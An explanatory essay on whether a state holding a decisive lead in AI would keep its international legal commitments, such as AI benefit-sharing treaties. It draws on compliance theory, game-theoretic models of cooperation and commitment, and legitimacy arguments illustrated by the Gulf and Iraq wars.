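# Would a state with a decisive AI lead keep its international legal commitments?

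## What the question asks and why states keep treaties

International law governs how states deal with one another, but there is no world government to enforce it when a powerful state breaks a treaty. States still keep most of their treaties, partly because they need each other for trade, alliances, and compliance in return. Advanced AI might free one state from much of that need, and it is an open question whether that state would still keep its commitments.

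Several researchers have proposed treaties under which the leading states commit to sharing part of their later gains from AI with allies, unaligned states or even rivals, in the hope of preventing an arms race. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out in *Treaty-Following AI* that such treaties have a weakness, because the states that lag behind may fear that the leader will break its promise once the gap in capability has grown large.

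Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on bargains struck before AI overtakes human abilities, gives a numerical example of such a case. The United States and China each hold 10 units of resources and have an even chance of winning the AI race. The winner will end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If both value each tenfold increase in resources equally (economists call this logarithmic utility), the gamble is worth the same to them as a guaranteed 100 units, since 100 is halfway between 1 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale. A treaty that splits the future evenly would guarantee each of them 5,000 units, so both should sign it.

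Now suppose the United States pulls far ahead and the promise falls due. It can hand over 5,000 units or keep all 10,000, and it no longer faces the uncertainty that made the bargain attractive. States today keep agreements partly to avoid sanctions and a damaged reputation. Forethought notes that these threats stop mattering if a great power can gain a decisive advantage over the others by reneging.

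### What makes a commitment binding

China would at least have the law on its side if the promise was legally binding. The basic rule, *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), appears in the preamble of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out how treaties work. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the parties call it. A "memorandum" can therefore be as binding as a document titled "treaty". According to the textbook chapter *The Law of Treaties*, whether a document is binding depends on whether the parties expressed a will to bind themselves.

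Custom, as well as treaties, can create legal obligations for states. *What Is International Law?* explains that custom is on the traditional list of sources in Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. A customary rule forms, without any signed agreement, when states widely follow a practice and come to regard it as law. The process is tacit, writes Raustiala (2000) in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, and a state can escape an emerging rule only by objecting to it regularly. A few rules, such as the ban on genocide, bind every state whether it consents or not.

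Rulings of the International Court of Justice can also bind states. All UN members are parties to the Court's Statute, and Shaw's textbook *International Law* describes the Court's function as deciding, under international law, the disputes that states submit to it. Article 94 of the UN Charter commits each member to comply with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party.

Unlike a treaty, a political declaration announces shared aims without creating a legal duty. Governments often prefer declarations because they are quick to agree and easy to revise. The classic example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states on both sides of the Cold War endorsed principles on borders and human rights. Breaking such a declaration can harm a government politically, but it is not a breach of law.

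The distinction affects how the injured state may respond. Any state may answer unwelcome conduct with unfriendly but lawful steps, such as cutting diplomatic relations. Only a legal breach permits countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful. Maas and Olasunkanmi give the examples of suspending treaty obligations and imposing sanctions that a trade agreement would normally forbid. The leading state can therefore drop the sharing promise without breaking the law if it was made in a summit communiqué, but if it was made in a treaty, dropping it gives China the right to take countermeasures. The value of that right depends on whether China still has any means of retaliating.

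### What a good record of compliance proves

Compliance means conduct that matches a legal obligation, whether or not the obligation caused it. Raustiala separates it from effectiveness, which he defines as the desired change in behaviour that a rule brings about. A state can comply fully with a treaty that has no effect on its behaviour. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly the level the industry wanted. The quotas changed almost nothing, and compliance looked nearly perfect, though evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data. After the Soviet collapse, pollution in the successor states fell along with industrial output, so their governments fully complied with environmental treaties that they had done nothing to carry out.

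A rule can also change behaviour when most people break it. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, but the limit still slows some of them down. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists travelling above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the first few months.

Louis Henkin, an American international lawyer, wrote in *How Nations Behave* that nearly all states meet "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (Meyer 2017) observes that discussions of whether international law works usually begin with this remark. Henkin offered it as evidence that law matters, but Raustiala points out that it would be just as true if the rules merely copied what states were already doing.

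Our world may be somewhat like that, because states choose which treaties to sign and seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) used this point in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* to object to a group of scholars they called the managerial school. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, its leading figures, held that states rarely cheat on purpose. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administration or economic upheaval, and argued that consultation repairs them better than punishment does.

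Downs and colleagues answer with a story about school orchestras. A school board member counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. The totals are about equal, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done without the treaty. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent. As the agreed cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. The threat of two periods of punishment for any violation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

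A simplified version of the logic fits on one line:

G ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

Here G is what a state gains by cheating once, L is what it loses in each of the n periods when the others punish it, and δ is the weight it gives to each period relative to the one before. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95. At that value, a state punished forever loses 19 times L. A state that can do without its treaty partners has an L close to zero, so even endless punishment will not deter it.

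The historical evidence mostly fits. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze land-based missile launchers at roughly existing levels, and its successor, SALT II, allowed the two superpowers' nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and compliance was much worse. Two American aircraft carriers were built at about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and Japan cheated systematically. Trade rules did become more demanding over the decades, but governments made retaliation against violators more automatic at the same time.

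Downs and colleagues acknowledge some cases that are awkward for their argument. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1991 START agreement made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. They reply that the cuts look deep only by comparison with a Soviet system that soon ceased to exist. This is persuasive for START but less so for the 1987 treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Downs and colleagues also grant that their argument has little force if states seldom face a real temptation to cheat in the areas that matter.

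Even with those concessions, the objection means that we can't simply infer from Henkin's sentence that a state with a large AI lead would keep its treaties. The good record comes disproportionately from treaties that the parties had little reason to break. A treaty's depth can also change after signature, because it depends on what a state would do if the treaty did not exist. If one of two evenly matched states pulls ahead, an agreement that required little of it may come to require a great deal. Under the sharing treaty, for example, the United States gives up nothing when it signs but must give up half of everything when payment is due.

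### Why states comply

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman tried to explain why states comply with international law using minimal assumptions, namely that states are selfish and have no particular affection for law. In a review of Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008), the political scientist Thompson reduces the theory to three incentives: states fear that others will stop cooperating in return, they fear punishment, and they want to look trustworthy to future partners.

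Koh (1999) argues in *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* that such calculation is only part of the explanation. Koh's example is seatbelts. Americans who had never worn them began to do so partly to avoid fines and injury. But federal standards also required belts in cars, cars buzzed at anyone who forgot to buckle up, and children grew up thinking that law-abiding people simply wear them. Koh reserves "compliance" for the stage at which people follow a rule because of outside rewards and penalties, and calls the later stage "obedience". Raustiala's wider sense of "compliance" covers both. Koh argues that states go through the same process as international rules work their way into national statutes, courts and official habits.

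Legitimacy is a motive somewhere between calculation and habit. Franck, in *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988), finds it surprising that states obey international rules when so little coercion backs them. His explanation is that a rule made through a proper procedure itself pulls states toward compliance. Koh doubts that the pull comes from the rule, and attributes it to peer pressure and to values the state has already absorbed.

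The table lists the main mechanisms. "Power" in the last column means any ability to hurt the complying state or to withhold something it wants.

| Mechanism | Example | Must other states have power over the complier? |
|---|---|---|
| Coinciding interest | A government that has never wanted nuclear weapons keeps the Non-Proliferation Treaty by carrying on as before. | No, though the interest has to last |
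| Reciprocity | A state leaves foreign embassies alone because its own diplomats live abroad. | Yes |
| Retaliation | Iraq respected Kuwait's border after a coalition drove its army out in 1991. | Yes |
| Reputation | A government honours an arms treaty that it has come to regret, so that others will sign the next one. | Yes: future partners must have something to offer |
| Legitimacy | A leading state follows an alliance's procedures so that the members accept its lead without threats or payment. | Partly: their willing support must be worth having |
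| Domestic law and officials | A national court enforces a ban on torture that the legislature has copied from a treaty into statute. | No |
| Internalized norms | A cabinet never discusses reviving the slave trade, whatever it might earn. | No |

Legitimacy is hard to classify because the word has two meanings. In Franck's sense, a state complies because it feels it ought to, which requires no outside power. In the table's sense, legitimacy affects a leading state's followers. A leader that wants them to follow willingly gives them some influence over it, even if none of them could harm it.

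In practice the mechanisms operate together, as Koh stresses, so past compliance is hard to interpret. A government that keeps a treaty usually has partners who could retaliate, courts that might object and officials who would find a breach embarrassing, and observers cannot easily tell how much each contributed. If compliance depends mostly on reciprocity, retaliation and reputation, a large AI lead threatens a great many treaties. If those three have mainly served to get rules started, and habit and domestic law now sustain them, much less would change. Downs and colleagues' argument tends to support the gloomier reading for any demanding treaty. Koh's tends to support the more hopeful one for rules that have had decades to become established, which would not include a new agreement about AI.

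### How large a lead

A decisive AI lead is an advantage in AI large enough that a state no longer needs other states for most of what it wants. This independence is a matter of degree. A country whose AI systems did most of its research and ran its factories might stop caring about foreign markets but still import minerals and fear its rivals' nuclear weapons. Reciprocity would then no longer give it a reason to keep its tariff commitments, but would still give it a reason to keep its arms control agreements. A state could therefore reasonably keep some of its treaties and drop others.

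A decisive strategic advantage is at the far end of the scale. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define it as a state's ability to get the outcomes it wants by every means of power and to keep that position permanently. They doubt that AI could provide such an advantage, but point out that foreign governments may act on the fear of it anyway.

Treaties bind states, but in the United States private companies build the leading AI systems. Patell and Guest expect this to matter less than it seems to, because governments can buy the capabilities they want or draw closer to the companies, and because rivals may treat company and state as one actor whether or not they are.

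The question about treaties is then both what the state would choose to do with its commitments once it was ahead and whether anything done beforehand could bind it. Patell and Guest distinguish two corresponding ways to make a promise credible. A state can convince others that it would not want to abuse its lead, or it can arrange matters so that it could not abuse its lead or would gain nothing by doing so.

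Both are difficult because of what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem and the type shift problem. The first is that a penalty that deters a state today may be trivial to the much stronger state it becomes. The second is that a state's leaders or aims may change after it has made a sincere promise. So even if China knew the present American government's intentions perfectly, it would not know what a later one would do with 10,000 units, and it has to decide whether to sign while the odds are still even.

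## The view that it would break commitments once they became costly

On the most pessimistic view, China should not count on the sharing promise at all. This view holds that states comply with demanding treaties only while they would lose more than they gained by breaking them, and that a large AI lead would reduce the losses. Two schools of thought support it, and both predate proposals for AI treaties.

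### The realist and rational-choice case

Realists hold that states put power and security before law because no authority stands above them. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the school, argued in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) that international law arises from states' shared interests and the distribution of power among them. He accepted that states keep the great majority of rules without compulsion, but thought compliance became a problem with the few rules that affect states' relative power.

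Morgenthau and the British historian E. H. Carr both considered international law more primitive than domestic law. E-International Relations' *E.H. Carr, Hans J. Morgenthau, and International Law* explains that Carr blamed the law's defects on this primitive character rather than on technical faults, so better drafting would not cure them. The jurist Lassa Oppenheim had gone further in 1905, writing that the law of nations can exist only if there is a balance of power among its members. An article in Russia in Global Affairs quotes this passage in defence of a multipolar world. John Mearsheimer, a later realist, argues that international institutions reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own, which would mean that a treaty between equals lasts only about as long as they remain equal.

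The American legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner use economics to reach a similar conclusion. In *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), they examined four old customs: neutrality in war, diplomatic immunity, the seizure of ships as prizes, and jurisdiction at sea. They found that in most cases each state was simply doing what suited it. They attributed the rest to bargains between pairs of states that expected to deal with each other again, or to coercion, which they compared to a monopolist cutting prices against smaller rivals. Their later book, *The Limits of International Law*, applies the same approach to treaties.

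Critics object that Goldsmith and Posner draw a false contrast between law and self-interest, because a legal rule can change what a state stands to gain or lose. This is a fair objection to the theory, but it gives only limited reason to expect a state with a decisive AI lead to keep its commitments. Legal rules change a state's incentives largely through the reactions of other states, and an AI lead would weaken those reactions.

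### How dependence sustains cooperation

A standard model from game theory makes the claim more precise. Two states have an agreement, and in each period each of them either keeps it or breaks it. Three payoffs matter to the leading state:

- T is what it gets in the period when it breaks the agreement while the other side still keeps it.
- R is what it gets in every period when both sides keep the agreement.
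- P is what it gets in every period after cooperation has ended.

Suppose that one breach ends cooperation for good, and let δ again be the state's weight on the future. Keeping the agreement forever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Breaking it now is worth T once and P ever after, or T + δP/(1 − δ). The state does at least as well by keeping the agreement if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

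which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

This is the earlier inequality for deterring cheating, with punishment that never ends. The one-time gain G is now T − R, and the loss L in each later period is R − P. The table shows how the required weight on the future changes with the payoffs.

| Position of the leading state | T | R | P | Required δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It depends on its partners | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
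| It does almost as well alone | 5 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.91 |
| It does better alone | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | No weight is enough |
| It depends on its partners, but a breach wins a huge prize | 50 | 3 | 1 | 0.96 |
| It does almost as well alone, but cooperation has become more valuable too | 5 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.45 |

In the first row, the state has to value next year at least half as much as this year, which most governments do. When P rises to 2.8, it has to be much more patient. When P exceeds R, the state would rather have no agreement than one both sides keep, so the formula gives a number above 1 and patience no longer helps.

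The meaning of P depends on the treaty. In a trade agreement, P is what the state earns after its partners restore their tariffs. AI would raise it if automated factories at home could make most of what the state used to import. In an alliance, P is the state's security without its allies' bases, intelligence or troops, and autonomous weapons might raise P here too. The laws of war rest partly on reciprocity, so P depends on how much the state suffers when its enemy also stops observing them. A state that fights mainly with machines has few soldiers for the enemy to capture, so it has less to fear if the enemy mistreats prisoners.

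At the weight of 0.95 that Downs and colleagues used, the state keeps its agreement until P reaches about 2.9. Cooperation was originally worth 2 units a period more than going alone, so the lead has to eliminate roughly 95 percent of that advantage before the state gains from a breach. A state could have a very large lead in AI and still not reach that threshold.

A lead might also increase the gain from a breach, as in the fourth row, where the state is as dependent as ever but the agreement still becomes fragile. δ also reflects both the state's patience and the chance that the relationship will last into the next period. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the American political scientist James Fearon, illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet every day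 for years does not help, because the victim of the first betrayal will be dead and unable to punish it.

The superpowers faced a version of this danger in the Cold War. Their Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences, which left each side exposed to the other's missiles. Forethought notes that this mutual vulnerability made defection less attractive. In the model's terms, the treaty kept P low for both sides, and an AI system that could reliably disable a rival's missiles would raise P for the side that had it.

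### The commitment problem

The leader's freedom to break agreements later also affects what other states will sign today. A commitment problem arises when both sides want a deal, but one will later gain by breaking it and cannot prove that it won't do so.

Fearon's model of preventive war shows that a state needs little ill will to break a commitment. In the model, one state is growing stronger and the other is declining. Each knows exactly what the other wants, their aims never change, and both consider war wasteful. The rising state would like to promise to keep its future demands moderate. But once the rising state is stronger, the declining state will accept harsher terms rather than fight, so the rising state will demand them. The declining state may therefore attack early, even if it expects no invasion, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

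Fearon applies this to the years before 1914, when German and Austrian leaders watched Russia's army grow. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace. But everyone could see that a stronger Russia would be able to push harder there and that Austria would have to accept it, so nobody had reason to offer such a deal. Fearon argues that this problem made Berlin more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the war by itself.

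Robert Powell, another political scientist, found a common mechanism behind several such cases. In his model, a bargain fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by avoiding a fight (Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*). For patient states in the simplest version, the declining side prefers to fight at once if

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the coming rise in the other side's chance of winning a war, and d is the share of the disputed prize that a war would destroy. If war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half or more, no rise is large enough, because a chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points.

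A nuclear war between the United States and China would probably destroy well over half of whatever they might fight over. On this model, China would not attack, however far behind it expected to fall, but it would still have no reason to believe the promise to share. It would sign knowing that the United States might break the promise and that it could do little in response.

The speed of the shift also matters. Suppose again that war would destroy 20 percent. A shift of 40 points in one year leads to a fight, but the same shift spread evenly over ten years does not, because the weaker side can make small concessions along the way. The treaty's original terms are still not kept, since the stronger state gets somewhat better terms at each renegotiation.

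Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies the argument to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could, by definition, safely abandon any agreement it had made while gaining that advantage. It is uncertain whether superintelligence would bring such an advantage, but Delaney puts the chance above 50 percent for a country that develops it alone. A reader who had spent some time on the question replied that the figure should be below 10 percent, because almost none of the weapons people imagine would reliably destroy a rival's ability to strike back.

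According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the higher estimate would be right only if superintelligence produced a very sudden leap in military power and undermined nuclear deterrence. A gradual increase in power would give rivals time to build their own systems or to interfere.

They also see a limit to the commitment problem. If superintelligence is this dangerous, they argue, states should prefer a world where nobody races to build it, and each will race only if it expects the others to. A treaty not to build superintelligence would then suit every state, provided that inspectors could verify compliance. That treaty would have to hold only while the parties were still roughly equal, whereas a sharing treaty lets the race go ahead and relies on the winner to share the benefits afterwards, when the losers can no longer force it to.

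### Why a state cannot easily prove its restraint

The leading state might try to show in advance that it could be trusted with a lead. Patell and Guest model this as a small game. The leader is either restrained and gains nothing by dominating its rival, or aggressive and gains a great deal, but the rival cannot tell which. The leader first sends a costly signal of restraint, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival does not attack, the leader obtains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

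Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war, and domination is worth 100 to an aggressive leader. Suppose also that the signal is a sunk cost, which the leader spends upfront and can't recover. Patell and Guest give the example of assigning researchers to work on making AI systems obey published rules of conduct. A restrained leader would spend up to 10 on the signal to avoid war. An aggressive leader would spend up to 110, because it would avoid war and also gain domination. It would therefore be willing to copy any signal that a restrained leader would send.

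Spreading the payments over future years makes no difference if the leader owes them regardless of how it behaves. Private diplomatic assurances are even weaker, because the leader gives up nothing by making them.

Costly signals work better for threats than for promises of restraint. A state that mobilises its army in a crisis shows that it cares about the outcome, since a state that cared less would not accept the expense. But the state with the worst intentions has the most to gain from looking harmless, so it has the most reason to pay for a signal of restraint.

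A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its word is more promising. Political scientists call this tying hands. In the game, it stops an aggressive leader only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination, which is 100 here. The power shift problem arises here too, because a penalty of 20 may deter a state today, when a breach would gain it 10, but fail once a breach would gain it 100.

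Public promises are the most familiar way of tying hands, because leaders may face audience costs if others see them break their word. Patell and Guest cite Takei (2025), who concluded from a survey experiment that audience costs can make assurances credible, but they doubt that the effect would be strong enough in this case. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments could punish the United States only if it still needed something from them later. A survey also probably could not reproduce the temptation of a lasting advantage over every other country.

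The type shift problem remains even if the rival trusts the present government completely. Patell and Guest let p be the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive before the advantage arrives. The rival will hold off from preventive war only if

p ≤ c/V

where c is what war would cost the rival and V is what it would lose by being dominated. If domination is ten times as bad as war, then the rival can tolerate a 10 percent chance of a change for the worse. That is not much when a promise has to last for years. If every change of government carried a 5 percent risk, three changes would bring the total to about 14 percent. Patell and Guest add that the approach of great power could itself alter what leaders want. No official has ever held power on that scale, so a record of moderation in ordinary politics is limited evidence.

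A rival's doubts about the technology make it less likely to attack the leader. Patell and Guest stress that a real adversary would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible and whether the United States was on course to get one. Consider a rival that expects the United States to build superintelligence alone and has the same 10 percent threshold for attacking. If it accepts Delaney's estimate that superintelligence has at least a 50 percent chance of giving a decisive advantage, it will hold off only if it puts the chance of hostile use below 20 percent. If it accepts his critic's estimate of under 10 percent, it should hold off even if it is certain of hostile intent. So a promise of restraint might be enough to prevent a war even if it is not reliable.

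In Fearon's model, any state that grows stronger will use its new strength to demand more. In Patell and Guest's, a restrained state would behave well with a decisive advantage, but nobody can know this beforehand. Realists tend to assume that Fearon's model describes all great powers. If they are wrong, a leading state might keep its treaties even though its rivals had been right not to trust it.

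### Commitments that would survive

The argument does not apply to rules that solve coordination problems, in which states need a common standard and lose out by departing from it. Examples include air traffic rules and the agreements that assign radio frequencies. Two satellites that transmit on the same frequency can block each other's signals, however powerful their owners are. In these cases T is smaller than R, so a state keeps the rule even if it gives no weight to the future. A dominant state could probably insist on the standard that suited it best, and would then have good reason to follow it.

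This argument also does not apply to rules that place no burden on the leader, and the leader would have an interest in treaties that mainly restrain others. If a future agreement let the leader keep its advanced AI systems and barred everyone else from building them, the leader would support it more than any other party.

Growth could make some promises easier to keep. Fixed payments, like fixed penalties, would be trivial for a much richer state. In the example from Forethought, if the United States had promised China 50 units, it could easily pay them out of its 10,000. The promise of 5,000 is much harder to keep because the amount owed grows with the winnings.

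Reputation might protect some other treaties. If a leader that still needed foreign minerals or a rival's nuclear restraint broke its trade agreements, its partners in those other areas might conclude that it could not be trusted. This gives the leader a reason to keep treaties it no longer needs, for the sake of those it does. The strength of that reason depends on how willing partners are to connect the issues, and a government that badly wants an arms agreement may decide to overlook a broken tariff promise.

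The leader might also expect to need a good reputation again later. Suppose that going alone yields 3.5 a year while the lead lasts and 1 a year after that, with T at 5 and R at 3. If the lead had no end in sight, the state would break its agreement. If it values each year at 0.95 times the year before and expects the lead to last no more than another 27 years, it does better by keeping the agreement. If it values each year at 0.8 times the year before, that limit drops to four years. These figures assume that other states would shun a treaty-breaker forever. Real governments usually forgive sooner, which would shorten both periods.

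A temporary lead can also tempt a state to act while it still can. Patell and Guest consider an aggressive leader that fears its rival will build powerful AI of its own and erase the lead. Such a leader might break its commitments to stop the rival from catching up. The prospect of future equality encourages good behaviour only if the leader cannot prevent equality or is willing to accept it.

### The treaties most at risk

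A promise to share the gains from AI is the most likely to be broken, because it comes due only when the leader's partners have nothing left to withhold. Pledges not to attack or coerce weaker states are almost as vulnerable, at least where the leader would gain from breaking them. These pledges matter most to other states, and they are also the ones that a decisive strategic advantage would make easiest to break without consequences. A restrained leader would not want to break them, but Patell and Guest's game suggests that its neighbours could not be sure of that in time.

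The leader has a reason to keep arms control agreements as long as its rivals can answer an attack with nuclear weapons, because it wants them to limit their arsenals too. It would lose that reason if AI took away their ability to retaliate. The rules on the treatment of prisoners would weaken more gradually, as machines replaced the leader's own soldiers, whom an enemy could capture.

The leader would break some trade commitments more readily than others. It might well keep its modest tariff promises, because breaking them would gain it little. It made deeper concessions, such as opening a protected industry to foreign competition, to get something in return. It would have the least reason to honour those in sectors where its own AI systems had replaced the imports.

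## The view that legitimacy would still be worth its price

A state that no longer fears punishment may still want other states to admit its inspectors, adopt its technical standards or keep dangerous technology away from terrorists. On this view, governments need fewer threats or rewards to do such things, and do them more reliably, when they believe they ought to, and a leader that breaks its treaties destroys that belief. The leader would therefore still have a reason to keep its treaties.

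### Why willing obedience costs less

Hurd (1999) writes in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* that people follow rules out of fear, for gain, or because they think the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed. Those who obey out of fear tend to stop when nobody is watching, so the ruler has to spend heavily on surveillance and enforcement. Each use of force also causes resentment, which makes people less likely to obey voluntarily next time. Those who obey for gain keep looking for a better offer, so the ruler has to keep paying them. Those who believe they owe obedience don't need to be guarded or paid, and most of the time they don't consider disobeying. Hurd grants that legitimacy costs more than coercion at first and saves money only in the long run.

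The German sociologist Max Weber thought that the powerful generally feel a need to justify their position. Under what he called legal-rational authority, people obey an office and its rules rather than a person, and the officeholder has to follow the rules too. A leading state that wants this kind of authority can't exempt itself from the law whenever it likes.

Margaret Levi, an American political scientist, drew a more practical version of the argument from the history of taxation. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), she described paying tax as "quasi-voluntary" because people choose to pay but know that the state punishes those who don't. They are more willing to pay if they trust the ruler to deliver what it promised and expect their neighbours to pay too. They don't need to revere the ruler, but a ruler who breaks bargains will have to force more of them to pay.

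Hurd argues that states behave in a similar way. They take one another's sovereignty largely for granted, which would be odd if they respected it only out of fear or for profit. But Hurd concedes that no method of detecting legitimacy gives a compelling answer.

### What the saving is worth when force becomes cheap

Let N be the number of states whose compliance the leader wants, s the share that won't comply willingly, and k the yearly cost of compelling each of those. The cost of rule is then

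C = s × k × N

Suppose the leader wants 100 states to follow its rules, and compelling one of them costs $10 billion a year in patrols, sanctions and troops. If 60 states won't comply willingly, the leader spends $600 billion a year. If most states regard its leadership as legitimate and only 10 hold out, it spends $100 billion, which saves it $500 billion. Even if staying legitimate costs the leader $200 billion a year, because it has to honour treaties it would rather drop, it is still $300 billion better off.

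AI could make compulsion much cheaper. Automated surveillance could detect evasion, AI administrators could run a blockade or an occupation, and autonomous weapons could fight without the casualties that turn voters against a war. If these tools cut the cost of compulsion to a tenth, legitimacy would save only $50 billion, a quarter of what it costs.

| Cost of compelling one state | Cost of rule without legitimacy | Cost of rule with legitimacy | Saving | Saving minus the $200 billion price |
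|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $600 billion | $100 billion | $500 billion | +$300 billion |
| $4 billion | $240 billion | $40 billion | $200 billion | 0 |
| $1 billion | $60 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion | −$150 billion |

In this example, legitimacy loses its advantage once compulsion costs 60 percent less than before. Even if resentment of harsh enforcement turned all 100 states against the leader, compelling them all at the new price would cost $100 billion, while ruling legitimately would cost $210 billion.

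But the price of legitimacy might fall too. If AI made the leader so rich that $200 billion in concessions felt like $20 billion, legitimacy would still be worth it. The sharing promise wouldn't become easier to keep, because it grows with the leader's wealth. Cheap surveillance might also make more states willing to comply. Levi's taxpayers paid more readily when they expected others to pay, and a leader that reliably caught cheats could similarly reassure states that were inclined to comply.

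### A winner that limits itself

The American political scientist G. John Ikenberry gave a historical version of the argument in *After Victory* (2001), which examines the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. The winner of such a war is at the height of its power and can expect to decline. It can use its advantage to take as much as possible straight away, or to build institutions that will still favour it when it is weaker. Other states will join willingly only if those institutions limit what the winner can do. The winner therefore accepts rules and gives its partners a regular say in decisions, and in return it gets an order that it doesn't have to enforce constantly.

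The 1945 settlement is his best example. The United States tied itself to its allies through NATO and new institutions for trade and finance. It gave up some freedom of action but little influence. More than sixty years later, it still had a privileged position in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

The Soviet threat also gave Washington a reason to treat its allies well, so the case doesn't isolate the value of legitimacy. Ikenberry replied that the Western institutions survived the Soviet collapse, even though fear alone should no longer have held them together.

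His argument applies less well to a state with a decisive strategic advantage, which would have no future weakness to insure against. A state that expected its AI lead to last ten or twenty years, or was unsure how long it would last, would be much more like the United States in 1945.

### Who paid for two wars against Iraq

If legitimacy saves money, the saving should show up in military budgets. The United States led two wars against Iraq, and the UN Security Council authorised only the first.

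Other countries paid most of the extra cost of the 1991 Gulf War. *Operations Desert Shield/Storm*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), says foreign governments had contributed $53.7 billion in cash, equipment and transport by April 1992. These contributions equaled about nine-tenths of the $60 billion that the Pentagon's comptroller had expected the war and its aftermath to cost, according to Time's *The Gulf War Off the Hook*. Foreign cash pledges alone were almost $800 million more than the White House budget office thought the operation required, according to GAO's *Desert Shield/Storm's Cost and Funding*. These figures cover only the added cost of the operation, and American taxpayers had already paid to raise and equip the forces.

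No comparable fund reimbursed the United States for the 2003 Iraq war. The Congressional Research Service estimated that Congress had provided about $815 billion for it through 2014. Allies that sent troops mostly paid for their own, and the United States covered transport and supplies for some.

Many of the countries that contributed money in 1991 had reasons to do so besides UN authorisation, so the contrast is weaker evidence for the value of authorisation than it looks. GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991) lists the main contributors as Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, Germany and South Korea. Kuwait was paying for its own liberation, and Saudi Arabia had an Iraqi army on its border. By the Pentagon's count, the three Gulf monarchies gave roughly two-thirds of the money, and they would probably have paid without a UN vote. Authorisation may have mattered more in Japan and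 Germany, where governments had to defend the expense to voters wary of foreign wars. Even if every dollar from those two and South Korea depended on it, the saving would have been less than $20 billion.

The wars also differed in ways that had little to do with the Security Council. The first reversed an invasion, with about six weeks of fighting. The second overthrew a government and led to years of occupation, and the banned weapons that were its main justification were never found. A UN mandate might not have made Germany pay in 2003, because, as Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) note in *International Relations Theory and the Case Against Unilateralism*, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder made clear he would oppose the invasion whether or not the Council approved it. NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo also lacked Council authorisation, yet many governments and lawyers came to regard it as legitimate.

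### Whether legitimacy held back the United States

The American political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth went on to examine whether a state without a peer suffers wider consequences for breaking rules. They had expected to find that it does. Both disapproved of the George W. Bush administration's foreign policy, and in 2003 they began a paper that used theories of international relations to argue against it. They never finished the paper because the theories kept failing to support their argument.

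In *World Out of Balance*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2008) test several supposed limits on American power. They looked for signs that other states had withdrawn cooperation after the United States broke or sidestepped rules, and found few. No European diplomat interviewed in 2003 said that the quarrel over Iraq had affected negotiations at the World Trade Organization. Little more than two months after the invasion, the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a scheme for stopping ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. France and Germany, which had opposed the war, were founding members.

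Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that legitimacy matters a great deal to a leading state but limits it only weakly and in some circumstances. One reason is that a powerful state can influence what others regard as legitimate. It can present a breach as a response to an emergency, or make up for it by providing benefits elsewhere. It can also break an old rule to start a new one. In 1945 President Truman clearly violated existing law by claiming the resources of the seabed next to American waters. Other coastal states wanted the same right and copied him, and within about five years the claim had become customary law.

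The evidence on cooperation is less decisive than it looks. France and Germany had their own reasons to stop weapons shipments, so their participation doesn't show that they still accepted American leadership. It suggests that a state that breaks treaties can still get cooperation when its partners' own interests favor it. Brooks and Wohlforth also accept that the United States might have won more compliance if it had broken fewer rules, and nobody can observe the help that other governments never offered.

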